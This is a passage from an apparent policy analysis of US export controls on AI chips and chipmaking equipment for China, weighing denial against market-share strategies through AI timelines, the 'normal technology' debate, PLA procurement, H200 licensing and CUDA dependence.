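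In such a future, a lead would matter enormously in the 2040s, but controls applied in the 2020s may no longer be effective by then. If the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking as much as critics fear, they could even have reduced the American compute advantage by the time it matters most.

One argument for delaying controls is that the United States could keep selling chips while a takeoff is far off, preserving China's dependence on them, and stop when a takeoff approaches. A chip sold in 2026 will be obsolete long before 2045, so selling it would do little to weaken the US position if takeoff happens then. The argument is much weaker for chipmaking machines, which stay useful for many years.

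Holding controls in reserve is seriously flawed because a ban on chip sales takes a year or two to affect Chinese models. If officials wait until takeoff begins and capability then doubles every four months, it will have grown at least eightfold before the ban works. They would have to act before takeoff, and forecasting takeoff is no easier than forecasting AGI. Rented compute suits this strategy much better because Washington can cut it off within months.

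The other problem is that China's dependence may not last even if Washington keeps selling, since Beijing is already building its own industry. If free sales would slow that effort only slightly, most of that dependence would be gone by the 2040s anyway, and the United States would have given up whatever the controls could achieve before then. The case for waiting to impose controls therefore requires long timelines, a fast takeoff, and controls that would greatly speed up Chinese chipmaking.

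### From a capability lead to lasting power

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States needs to be. None had a clear answer, and the policies they supported implied that a larger lead is always better.

Supporters of racing often hope for a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a technological lead large enough for complete world domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being one step ahead would be enough. They imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability and suggest that a country might need to be at level 30 while its rivals are at level 15. Suppose each level is a doubling of capability. If capability doubled every four months, a fifteen-level lead would take five years. An eight-month lead would be enough only if capability doubled about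 every sixteen days.

Much then depends on how quickly the leader can put its AI to use. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Armed forces face further obstacles, because even a brilliant weapon design has to go through procurement, production and training. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research on earlier general-purpose technologies that suggests quick military dominance is unlikely, partly because military strength depends on large numbers of weapons, which robots cannot yet build quickly.

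Software can spread faster than hardware, so an advantage in cyberattacks might be useful within weeks. That makes the lag in hacking ability matter more than the lag on general benchmarks. But temporarily disabling a rival's networks would not by itself give the leader lasting power.

China's nuclear weapons are a more basic obstacle. The United States could not use its lead to force China to submit on a matter China considered vital unless it also removed China's ability to retaliate. AI might make that possible by finding submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by making missile defence nearly perfect. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them, but they are less sure that anyone can predict what a superintelligence could do. Even if such systems could work, the United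 States would have to design, build and deploy them during its lead, and it could not safely test whether they would stop every missile.

The leader would also have to be willing to act. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to stop the Soviet programme. A government with a lead in AI might hesitate for the same reasons, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that it might not trust its own AI. Officials who feared losing control of their most capable systems would be reluctant to put them in charge of weapons or cyberattacks, and could spend much of an eight-month lead checking whether they were safe to use.

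## Whether controls pay if AI is a normal technology

An eight-month lead matters a great deal only if AI can change the balance of power within months. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect AI's large effects to take decades. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that it will spread through society about as slowly as earlier tools did. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

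### Invention, application and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three kinds of progress. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Application turns these methods into products. Adoption happens when people and firms change how they work in order to use these products.

Invention can be very fast, but application is slower where mistakes can do serious harm, because developers have to learn how a system fails in real use. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because engineers could not safely let them learn by trial and error. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in the company's own tests, then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which meant the doctor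 already suspected it.

Adoption is usually even slower. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity figures. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they trained and organised workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument holds even if invention speeds up without limit, because the benefits and dangers of AI come mainly from its use. A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would therefore not refute their account of the economy, though it would count against their separate prediction that AI's role in AI research will grow gradually.

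### Arms races and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor define an arms race as competitors deploying more and more powerful AI without adequate oversight. Companies do this when other people suffer the consequences of accidents, and regulators have stopped it before in industries such as meatpacking and aviation. Narayanan and Kapoor see less reason for countries to race, because a country that puts unsafe AI in its own hospitals suffers most of the accidents itself. They compare civilian AI to nuclear power, which never led to an arms race, rather than to nuclear weapons.

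"AI as Normal Technology" explicitly leaves out military AI, and its discussion of arms races also excludes cyberattacks on other countries. BIS defended its 2023 chip rules on military grounds. The essay gives good reason to doubt that China and the United States are in a winner-takes-all economic race, but it does not address the official military reason for the controls.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that build resilience, a society's capacity to limit harm and recover from it, to nonproliferation, which limits who can obtain powerful AI. Their examples of nonproliferation include export controls on hardware, licences for developers and bans on models with published weights. They object that the necessary knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so governments would need ever harsher enforcement. They also fear that if a few models ran everything, one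 flaw would affect everyone, and that officials who relied on keeping AI scarce would neglect other defences. The worry about a few dominant models applies better to licences than to chip controls, which leave American companies free to compete with one another.

Their alternatives include early-warning systems, whistleblower protections, and helping defenders use AI to find weaknesses in their own software. They think most of these would help however AI develops. They recommend encouraging open models, but cautiously, and admit that doing so could make a superintelligence harder to control.

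### What the second essay concedes

Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a response to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson agreed with them about jobs but thought AI's dangers called for extraordinary government action. He had written that he could understand treating AI as normal and letting Nvidia sell powerful chips to China.

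Kapoor and Narayanan do not draw that conclusion from their own view. They call chip controls "a modest intervention" because countries routinely restrict sensitive exports to keep a lead, and they accept that reasonable people can disagree about where to draw the line. They reserve the word "extraordinary" for measures that act on predicted harm, burden companies that did not cause it, or bypass normal lawmaking. Chip controls are less modest by those tests than Kapoor and Narayanan suggest. The November rule on remote access acts on predicted harm, restricts data-centre operators that have not carried out any attacks, and took effect before the public could comment.

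Kapoor and Narayanan's main criticism is that chip controls are "far less effective" at stopping dangerous capabilities from spreading. Models with published weights are only months behind the best models, and developers widely sell access to the best ones. A government determined to stop the spread would have to restrict the models as well, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect each restriction to create pressure for another. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* reports one such restriction in 2026, by the Trump administration on foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models.

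The criticism is right about dangers that need only one copy of a model, since a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack can run it on a few chips. Using AI across an army or an economy takes many copies, so chip controls can limit how widely China uses AI while doing almost nothing to keep a dangerous model away from a small group.

### Whether spreading a technology matters more than inventing it

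Narayanan and Kapoor draw on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that countries gain power much more by using a general-purpose technology across their whole economy than by inventing it first. In his account, Germany led the United States in chemistry before the First World War, but the United States became the leading industrial power because it had many ordinary engineers who could bring machine production into one industry after another.

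The Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) uses Ding's argument to make a case against the chip controls. It argues that if the race has no finish line, a country gains little by delaying a rival.

If AI is a normal technology, export controls could matter more for how many Chinese factories and offices use AI than for which country trains the best model, because running AI across an economy takes chips. That depends on whether a lack of chips is what limits Chinese firms' use of AI. ChinaTalk's spring estimate of demand implied that running China's AI services around the clock needed less than a tenth of the country's chips. If that is roughly right, skills and organisation were holding back Chinese adoption more than hardware was. Alibaba has since warned of a worsening hardware shortage, so this may be changing.

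### What a compute gap is worth when adoption is slow

If AI spreads over decades, whether the controls worked doesn't depend on any single date T. A compute gap gives a small advantage each year, and a larger one in years when people use AI more. The controls could therefore be strongest in the years when people use AI least and a gap gives the smallest advantage.

The earlier example with invented numbers can be extended to show this. With controls, the United States starts with 10 times China's compute and the ratio shrinks by a factor of 1.2 a year. Without them it starts with 4 times. Suppose also that the use of AI grows by 40 per cent a year, and that the value of the controls in year t is the difference between the two ratios multiplied by the amount of AI in use:

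value = (ratio with controls − ratio without) × 1.4ᵗ.

| Year | AI in use | Value if controls do not speed up Chinese chipmaking | Value if the ratio would have stayed at 4 without controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 5.4 | 13 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 29 | 28 | −69 |

If controls do not speed up Chinese chipmaking, slow adoption of AI is no argument against them. The use of AI grows faster than the gap shrinks, so each year of controls is worth more than the last. If use grew by less than 20 per cent a year, the value would fall instead. If controls greatly speed up Chinese chipmaking, the losses come late, when AI is widely used, and far exceed the early gains. How much the controls have sped up Chinese chipmaking therefore matters even more to someone who accepts the normal-technology view than to someone who expects AGI in 2028. Including lost sales, which the calculation leaves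 out, would lower every figure in the last two columns.

### Military and cyber uses of present systems

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), are already trying to buy AI. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick) draws on thousands of PLA procurement documents from the past three years. In August 2025 one unit asked for a system built on a DeepSeek model to translate text, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another request was for DeepSeek-based software to command a group of unmanned vehicles, and in March 2025 a unit in Anhui wanted a cyber training range capable of "intelligent attack". *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) covers similar requests from 2023 and 2024 for command, surveillance and targeting tools. The documents don't show what the PLA received or how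 well it worked, but they make it hard to argue that chips have no military value before AGI.

The United States could try to deny chips to the PLA alone through an end-user control, which forbids sales to named organisations or for named purposes. A general control covers a whole country. CSIS's *Blocking China’s Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* explains that Washington switched from end-user controls to a general control in October 2022 because resellers inside China were passing chips to the military. American companies had obeyed the ban on military customers. Researchers who reviewed 21,088 Chinese military contracts from 2020 found that every purchase of AI chips specified an American product.

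End-user controls still fail to keep advanced chips from some blacklisted institutions. Baptista (2026), in *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does research on missiles and military aircraft, bought two H200s in October for 874,700 yuan, or about $123,000. The university has been on the Entity List, BIS's list of restricted foreign organisations, since 2001. Its management school was the buyer, so the purchase doesn't prove that the chips were for a weapons project. But its cybersecurity school had also rented two servers, each with eight H200s, for seven months. Each server cost about 441,000 yuan, or some 7,900 yuan per chip per month, so the price of one purchased chip would have paid for more than four years of rental. The Wire China's *Nvidia’s China Partners and the PLA*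 (2026) found that at least 23 Chinese companies that Nvidia lists as partners had won bids to supply blacklisted or military-linked institutions since 2022, though not every deal included Nvidia products.

General controls have not closed this route either. Baptista notes that Northwestern Polytechnical also rented A100 and A800 chips, which no Chinese buyer may import. WireScreen (2026), a business-intelligence company, analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025 and found over 540 that named particular AI chips. The orders tend to be small, and many involve a single eight-chip server or rented computing power, according to Thubron's *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims*. Nvidia argues that a few dozen second-hand chips would not power advanced military AI, and that China has enough of its own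 chips for every military use. But an eight-chip server is enough to adapt an existing model to military work, and a laboratory that needs only one can afford a smuggler's price.

General controls probably affect the PLA more through the commercial models it adopts. McFaul and Bresnick point out that companies such as DeepSeek, rather than the government, make China's best models, and that many of these companies train on American-designed chips. An end-user control can't keep DeepSeek's models from the PLA, because the company publishes its weights and any military unit can download them. A general control can delay DeepSeek's next model or make it worse, but the PLA could still download an open model from another country.

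Many weapons do not need large models. Gupta and Reddie's *The LLM Mirage* (2026) describes Ukrainian forces using models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. It also cites a Chinese-made image dataset for training a model to find the radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. Neither kind of chip control would do much about systems like these. Bresnick, who favours strict controls, accepts that computer vision often runs without advanced chips, but expects controls to matter more for combining sensor data, running language models and helping commanders make decisions.

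The case for general controls is stronger for cyberattacks. American models are well ahead of Chinese ones in tests of hacking ability, and an attacker with more compute can search more software for weaknesses. The delay between invention and use is also shorter. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves observe that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt the technology. Better defences for hospitals and power grids would still be useful whether the attacker used American chips, Chinese chips or no AI.

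Bresnick calls the controls a delaying tactic that gives the Pentagon time. He thinks the American military has to use that time to protect its forces against AI-enabled surveillance and to adopt AI effectively. If it does neither, a delay of a year or two leaves it in much the same position when the PLA catches up.

### Running more copies, industrial lead and surveillance

The economic case for general controls is that they limit how many copies of a model China can run. Somala, in *Ban the H20*, argued that American policy concentrated on chips for training and neglected those for running models, such as the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. That would be a serious gap if AI's value comes from wide use. End-user controls would not close it, because the users are ordinary Chinese firms. But slowing hospitals and factories is harder to defend than denying an army its weapons,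 and the United States would have to maintain the controls for decades.

Cheap electricity might eventually undo this advantage. *Chip Production Policy Won't Matter as Much as You'd Think* points out that a chip a quarter as efficient is still competitive for running models if electricity costs less than a quarter as much. But at today's chip prices, electricity is a small part of the cost. An H200 draws about 700 watts, or some 6,100 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs around $600 at 10 cents each. Northwestern Polytechnical paid about $61,500 a chip, so five years of electricity would add roughly 5 per cent. Cheap power will matter much more if China learns to make good chips cheaply.

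The goal of keeping an industrial lead in chipmaking supports equipment controls more than chip controls. According to CSIS, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands together account for nearly 90 per cent of world sales of advanced chipmaking equipment, and a Chinese competitor would have to replace nearly a dozen kinds of extremely complex machine. A ban on selling chips protects the lead less well because it gives Chinese chip designers the customers their American rivals lose. A list of forbidden military buyers does not protect the lead.

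Surveillance calls for narrower measures than a general ban on advanced chips, which may hardly affect the computer vision used to recognise faces and number plates. Restrictions on police agencies and the companies that equip them are better targeted, and in 2019 the United States added several Chinese surveillance companies to the Entity List over abuses in Xinjiang. These restrictions are as easy to evade as the military ones. General chip controls would matter more if the state began using large language models to read its citizens' messages, because doing that for a whole population takes a lot of compute.

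### Had AI progress reached a plateau?

The Brookings commentary of February 2026 favoured looser controls if superintelligence was not imminent. It argued that the models themselves had stopped improving much, not that adoption would be slow. It cited modest gains on selected benchmarks "with no dramatic breakthroughs", analysts who regarded the leading models as interchangeable commodities, and Zhipu's GLM-5, a Chinese model with similar coding ability that relied entirely on Chinese chips.

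Later results contradict most of this. By May, a model had nearly reached the task length that the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert had not expected until the end of the year. In November, METR found that Anthropic's pace of improvement had roughly doubled. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, mentions that an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry.

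The leading models also did not become interchangeable. In CAISI's cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.5 solved more than twice as many tasks as the best Chinese model. GLM-5 has also become a weaker example, because the new limits on rented American chips may help delay its successor, GLM-5.5. A company that has trained one good model on Chinese chips may still need American chips to keep up.

The best evidence on the other side is Naam's finding that progress on real work inside OpenAI, though it continued, fell well short of popular forecasts. Naam's data and the redactions in METR's report leave the speed of improvement in doubt, but it is no longer reasonable to say that progress has plateaued.

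A case for moderate controls never depended on AI progress reaching a plateau, and the failure of the plateau claim doesn't mean that superintelligence is near. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, O'Shaughnessy (2023) warned that belief in imminent superintelligence could push chip restrictions to extremes where their harms would outweigh their benefits. He also doubted that larger models would keep bringing large gains, and three years of progress have weakened that argument. His warning about harms still applies, because better models are not by themselves evidence that a stricter control would do more good than harm.

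### How far adoption has gone

Evidence against a plateau in AI's capabilities is not evidence against slow adoption, because people may make little use of what AI can do. Narayanan and Kapoor's own figures are from August 2024, which is old for such a fast-moving subject. At that time, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. In a more recent survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported no effect on their firms. Thompson found that economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had looked easy to automate.

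These figures fit slow adoption well, though national statistics would be late to show a sudden change. They are a poor guide to what happens inside AI companies, where programmers can adopt a new tool as soon as it exists and a program can often check whether the code works. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, wrote about 90 per cent of its own code. A fast takeoff would begin in these companies, so it could be well under way while hospitals and factories were still deciding which AI tools to buy.

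### Objections to the normal-technology view

The same reply accepts much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about slow institutions, but rejects the conclusion that AI is therefore normal. It argues that slow adoption is a fact about institutions, and that a gradual change can still be unlike any before it. It also disputes the comparison with personal computers, which took much longer to spread than smartphones, search engines and social media. The reply is right that smartphones are a closer match for a chatbot, but the redesigned factory still seems the better comparison for a hospital that wants AI to make diagnoses.

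Two of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions can be tested. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* claims that both predictions are already proving false. It cites a projection that AI will match the best human forecasters by mid-2027, and a 2025 study in which GPT-4 won most debates against people when it had personal information about them. Neither is enough to refute the predictions, because the projection is only that AI will match the best forecasters, and people in the debates gave up nothing by changing their minds. But if AI clearly outperformed the best human forecasters, that would undermine Narayanan and Kapoor's belief that people are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict.

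The reply's most important objection for policy is that a government cannot prepare only for the most likely future. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome, but an unlikely catastrophe can deserve more attention than a likely inconvenience, since its importance depends on probability multiplied by harm. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that nobody has a sound basis for estimating these probabilities, because there are no similar past events to count and no model is precise enough. They add that the effects of a policy are also uncertain, so a restriction meant to prevent a catastrophe could make one more likely.

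Even if the objection is right, it supports chip controls only against the dangers that they reduce. *AI is Not Normal Technology* gives engineered pathogens as its most concrete example of a catastrophe. A group that wanted AI's help in designing one would need very little compute, so chip controls would hardly hinder it, and screening orders for synthetic DNA would protect people much better. Chip controls could do more against a fast takeoff that gave China's military a sudden advantage, because that would take a great deal of compute. Someone who thinks AI will probably be normal, but sees a one-in-twenty chance of a fast takeoff in the next few years, can reasonably support chip controls as insurance.

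## Denying chips or selling them

A denial strategy withholds advanced chips and chipmaking tools from China to hold back its AI. American companies lose their Chinese customers under these controls, and some officials and executives think that keeping those customers would do more for American AI. They favour a market-share strategy, which means selling chips, including to China, so that the world's AI keeps running on American technology. The United States has tried parts of both strategies since 2022, and Nvidia's H200 chip is the closest thing to a test of either strategy.

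### The case for selling

Selling chips to China is supposed to help the United States in three ways. The revenue pays for research on the next generation of American chips. The sales keep Chinese programmers writing for Nvidia's CUDA, so switching to Huawei's chips would mean rewriting and retesting a lot of software. They also take business from Huawei, leaving it less money to spend on its chips and fewer users to find faults in them. If this works, China will still need American chips years from now, and Washington could cut it off in a crisis.

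Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has been the loudest advocate of this strategy, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. He said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, has also defended H200 sales. He said in January that sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

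Nvidia has a commercial interest in the argument. It sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, and its indirect business with Chinese companies is probably much larger. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) cites a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the November rule on remote access could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Huang could still be right about how sales affect the United States, but his confidence is not independent evidence that he is.

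The claim about research money is currently the weakest part of the case. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told analysts in November that the new rules would not reduce total revenue because so many other customers were waiting for its newest chips. If so, Nvidia would have plenty to spend on research without China. Chinese revenue would matter more if demand elsewhere fell and Nvidia had chips it could not sell.

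### The case for denial

Supporters of denial reply, as Bresnick does, that China will buy American chips and build its own industry at the same time. Chinese officials have reportedly told AI laboratories to run their finished models on Chinese chips, which would leave Nvidia's chips for research and training.

That division of labour is a serious problem for the market-share strategy. Huawei's chips are good enough to run many models but poor for training new ones. If Beijing reserves the work of running models for Huawei and lets Nvidia supply chips for training, Nvidia's sales take few orders from Huawei. They instead meet a need that Huawei cannot yet meet, and they add to China's computing power as soon as data centres install the chips.

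### How Washington opened the door to the H200

In December 2025, President Trump cleared the sale of Nvidia's H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 belongs to the Hopper generation, which came before Blackwell and the newest generation, Rubin. Nvidia had also asked to sell Blackwell chips, but the administration never agreed.

BIS published the rule that implemented the decision on 15 January 2026. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips, under several conditions:

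- Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed 50 per cent of the quantity shipped to American customers for use in the United States, and could not reduce the production capacity available to those customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.
- Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers and, according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*, certify that they would not put the chips to military use.
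- The chips had to pass through the United States on their way to China, so that the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff. Brookings notes that some commentators regard this as an illegal fee for a licence.

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the licensing data, as the committee announced in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies had applied to ship 3.4 million chips. BIS approved 879,868, or about a quarter, according to the Hindustan Times article *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026). The approvals included 75,000 Nvidia chips for Tencent and a similar number of AMD chips for a Tencent subsidiary.

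The customer checks did not exclude companies that the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* lists approvals for four of them: 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD. These make up 31 per cent of all the chips approved. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that Chris McGuire, a former US official, called the share "astonishing" and doubted that the Commerce Department had done a serious security review.

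### What Beijing let in

Hardly any of the chips Washington approved reached Chinese data centres at first. By mid-May 2026, around ten Chinese companies had permission to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but none had received any. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* attributes this to the Chinese Communist Party's restrictions on purchases. In July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

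ByteDance and Tencent took their first deliveries of Nvidia H200 chips in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* adds that this meant keeping the chips in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

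By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to two unnamed people cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. In July, Chinese officials were reportedly willing to allow imports of fewer than 200,000 in total, for training only.

For comparison, the Institute for Progress put China's total computing power for 2026 at 4.6 million H100-equivalents. The table counts each H200 as one H100-equivalent because the two chips have about the same peak speed. It also counts each AMD chip as one, although that chip is somewhat faster. The last row counts "several" companies as five.

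| Chips | Number | Compared with China's total |
|---|---|---|
| Companies asked to ship | 3.4 million | 74% |
| BIS approved | 880,000 | 19% |
| Reportedly waiting in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 13% |
| Large internet companies received | 50,000 | 1% |

The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At an assumed price of $25,000 a chip, sales of $2.4 billion would amount to fewer than 100,000 H200s, even if Nvidia sold no other Hopper products to China that quarter. Earlier quarters can't explain much of the difference, since Kessler described shipments as very small in July. Nvidia or an intermediary may still own most of the stock, or the two sources may have overestimated it.

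On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that Kress, who was running the company after Huang's resignation the week before, gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, according to Marketplace's *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO and chairman* (2026), so it may well ask to sell again. In late 2026 the sales are still legal under the January rule, but Beijing had already refused most of them before Nvidia stopped shipping.

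### Whether Washington can keep China dependent

Chinese companies wanted the chips. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on mainland China's unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier. Yet Beijing kept out most of the chips that Washington had approved, while Alibaba and Tencent were complaining of shortages.

This weakens the case for the market-share strategy, because the Chinese government decides how dependent its companies may become on American chips. It can let in enough Nvidia chips for its best laboratories to keep training models and reserve the remaining orders for Huawei. A lower price or a better American chip would make companies more eager to buy, but might also make officials more eager to protect Huawei.

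China used the sales to fill its chip shortage much less than supporters of denial had predicted, because Beijing's import limits kept most of the H200s out of Chinese data centres after Washington allowed their sale. But Beijing could change those limits quickly. If the reports from Hong Kong are right, it could add more than a tenth to China's computing power by admitting chips that are already near the mainland.

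Beijing's choice also suggests that Chinese officials are planning for a longer contest. A government that expected AI to settle the balance of power in 2027 or 2028 would be unlikely to leave several hundred thousand good chips in storage to protect a domestic supplier. But the officials may simply have been bargaining, or relying on the chips that Chinese companies could rent abroad until November.

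The episode cannot show whether open sales from the beginning would have kept China dependent. Washington offered the H200 after three years of controls, taxed it, limited the quantity and could have withdrawn the offer at any time, so Beijing had good reason to distrust it as a supplier. Beijing might have been less wary in 2021, before the controls, but the United States cannot restore those conditions by issuing licences.

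### How long software dependence will last

The market-share strategy works only if Chinese developers stay with CUDA even after they have a good alternative. Much of the evidence that they would stay doesn't distinguish loyalty to the software from a shortage of chips. China's leading laboratories still rely heavily on Nvidia's processors for their flagship models, especially in the early stages of training, according to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. But they would need those processors even if every program ran equally well on Huawei's, because Huawei makes too few chips and each is weaker than Nvidia's. This also explains the high price of H200s.

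ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's weaker RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules, at a combined list price above $35 billion. That is almost three times the AI chip revenue Huawei expected for all of 2026. These cards do not offer the best performance available, so the companies are probably buying them partly for the familiar software, though price and prompt delivery may matter as much.

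There is also good evidence that developers can leave CUDA, since DeepSeek has adapted its V4 model to Huawei's chips and Zhipu trained GLM-5 on Chinese chips alone. Moving a finished model to new chips is easier than moving a training run, and if AI spreads through China's economy, most of the country's chips will probably be running finished models. Mainly the laboratories would then still depend on CUDA, and they are a small part of the market but matter most to a race.

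AI may reduce dependence on CUDA. Programmers stay with it partly because rewriting and testing code takes a lot of skilled labour, and AI is becoming very good at that work. If the AI Futures Project is right that an automated coder could arrive by 2028, a Chinese company could soon have AI rewrite its software for Huawei's chips at little cost. If AI progress were slow, CUDA would remain an obstacle for longer, but Huawei would also have more years to improve its own software. The evidence supports several more years of dependence on CUDA for training, but gives little reason to expect it to last for decades.

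### When the costs and benefits arrive

A chip sold to China adds to its computing power within months, while any effect on the Chinese chip industry builds up over years. Let f be the number of years by which one year of open sales postpones the date when Chinese chips close the compute gap. After n years of sales, the postponement is

f × n.

Suppose f is 0.5. If transformative AI arrives after two years, the sales will have delayed China's catching up by one year. That delay does not help if Chinese chipmakers were still far behind anyway, and Chinese laboratories will have had the extra chips when they mattered. If AI arrives after 15 years, the delay is seven and a half years, and the first chips sold will have worn out or become obsolete long before then. On these numbers, denying chips is the better policy only if timelines are short.

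But if f is only 0.05, fifteen years of open sales delay Chinese chipmaking by just nine months. The United States would have supplied China with chips throughout and received little in return except revenue. Long timelines therefore favour sales only if sales also slow Chinese chipmaking substantially, which requires Chinese companies to keep choosing Nvidia and Beijing to let them.

The argument for selling chips and the argument that controls backfire both depend on how much the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking (f), which is unknown. If f is low, selling chips can't slow Chinese chipmaking much. The H200 episode suggests that f is low today, because Beijing limited imports to stop them from displacing Chinese chips.

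### Exporting whole systems to other countries

The contest for market share extends to the rest of the world. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of American companies use the program to offer foreign buyers complete packages, from chips and cloud services to models, security and applications, and the US government helps with financing and diplomacy. A country that had built its public services on such a package would find it harder to switch to Huawei than one that had bought only chips.

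These exports are much easier to defend on short timelines than sales to China, because they add to China's computing power only if Chinese companies rent or smuggle the chips. Strict licensing is meant to prevent that, but it can also discourage the customers the programme is designed to attract. HeadTopics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO as Open-Weight AI and Chip Export Rules* explains that until November 2026, companies in Singapore and some other countries could buy advanced chips for their data centres without a licence. After a new rule required one, Nvidia told manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro not to ship servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Indonesia. An executive at a cloud company told the Financial Times that "no one knows how to apply" for the licence.

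A buyer planning to use American systems for ten years wants assurance that the chips will keep coming, while an official trying to stop diversion wants to be able to refuse any shipment. Chatham House argues that Washington's frequent policy changes give partners a reason to spread their digital infrastructure among several countries, which is the opposite of what the export programme is for. BIS could ease the conflict by approving a data centre once, inspecting it regularly and letting its operator buy chips freely as long as it passes.

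Some of the conflict would remain even if licensing were quick and predictable. In Southeast Asia, Chinese tenants pay for much of the data centre construction. Aolani, a Singaporean company, planned to lease computing power to ByteDance. After the November rule, some of Aolani's bankers stopped issuing credit worth about $500 million. If Washington excludes tenants like ByteDance, fewer data centres will run on American chips unless local customers or American subsidies replace the lost rent.

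### Mixed policies

A government can also sell older chips to China while refusing it the machines to make new ones. The chips bring in revenue and compete with Huawei's, and without the machines China finds it harder to make its own replacements. This policy makes sense if timelines are long, since the machines stay useful for much longer than the chips. But if timelines are short, denying chips should take priority, because chip sales help China at once, while a new ban on machines takes until about 2030 to affect Chinese models.

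Restricting equipment under this policy requires the cooperation of the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make many of the machines. The policy also depends on China allowing imports of older chips. If China continues to limit them, the policy will have much the same effect as denying it chips, though Nvidia will earn a little extra income.

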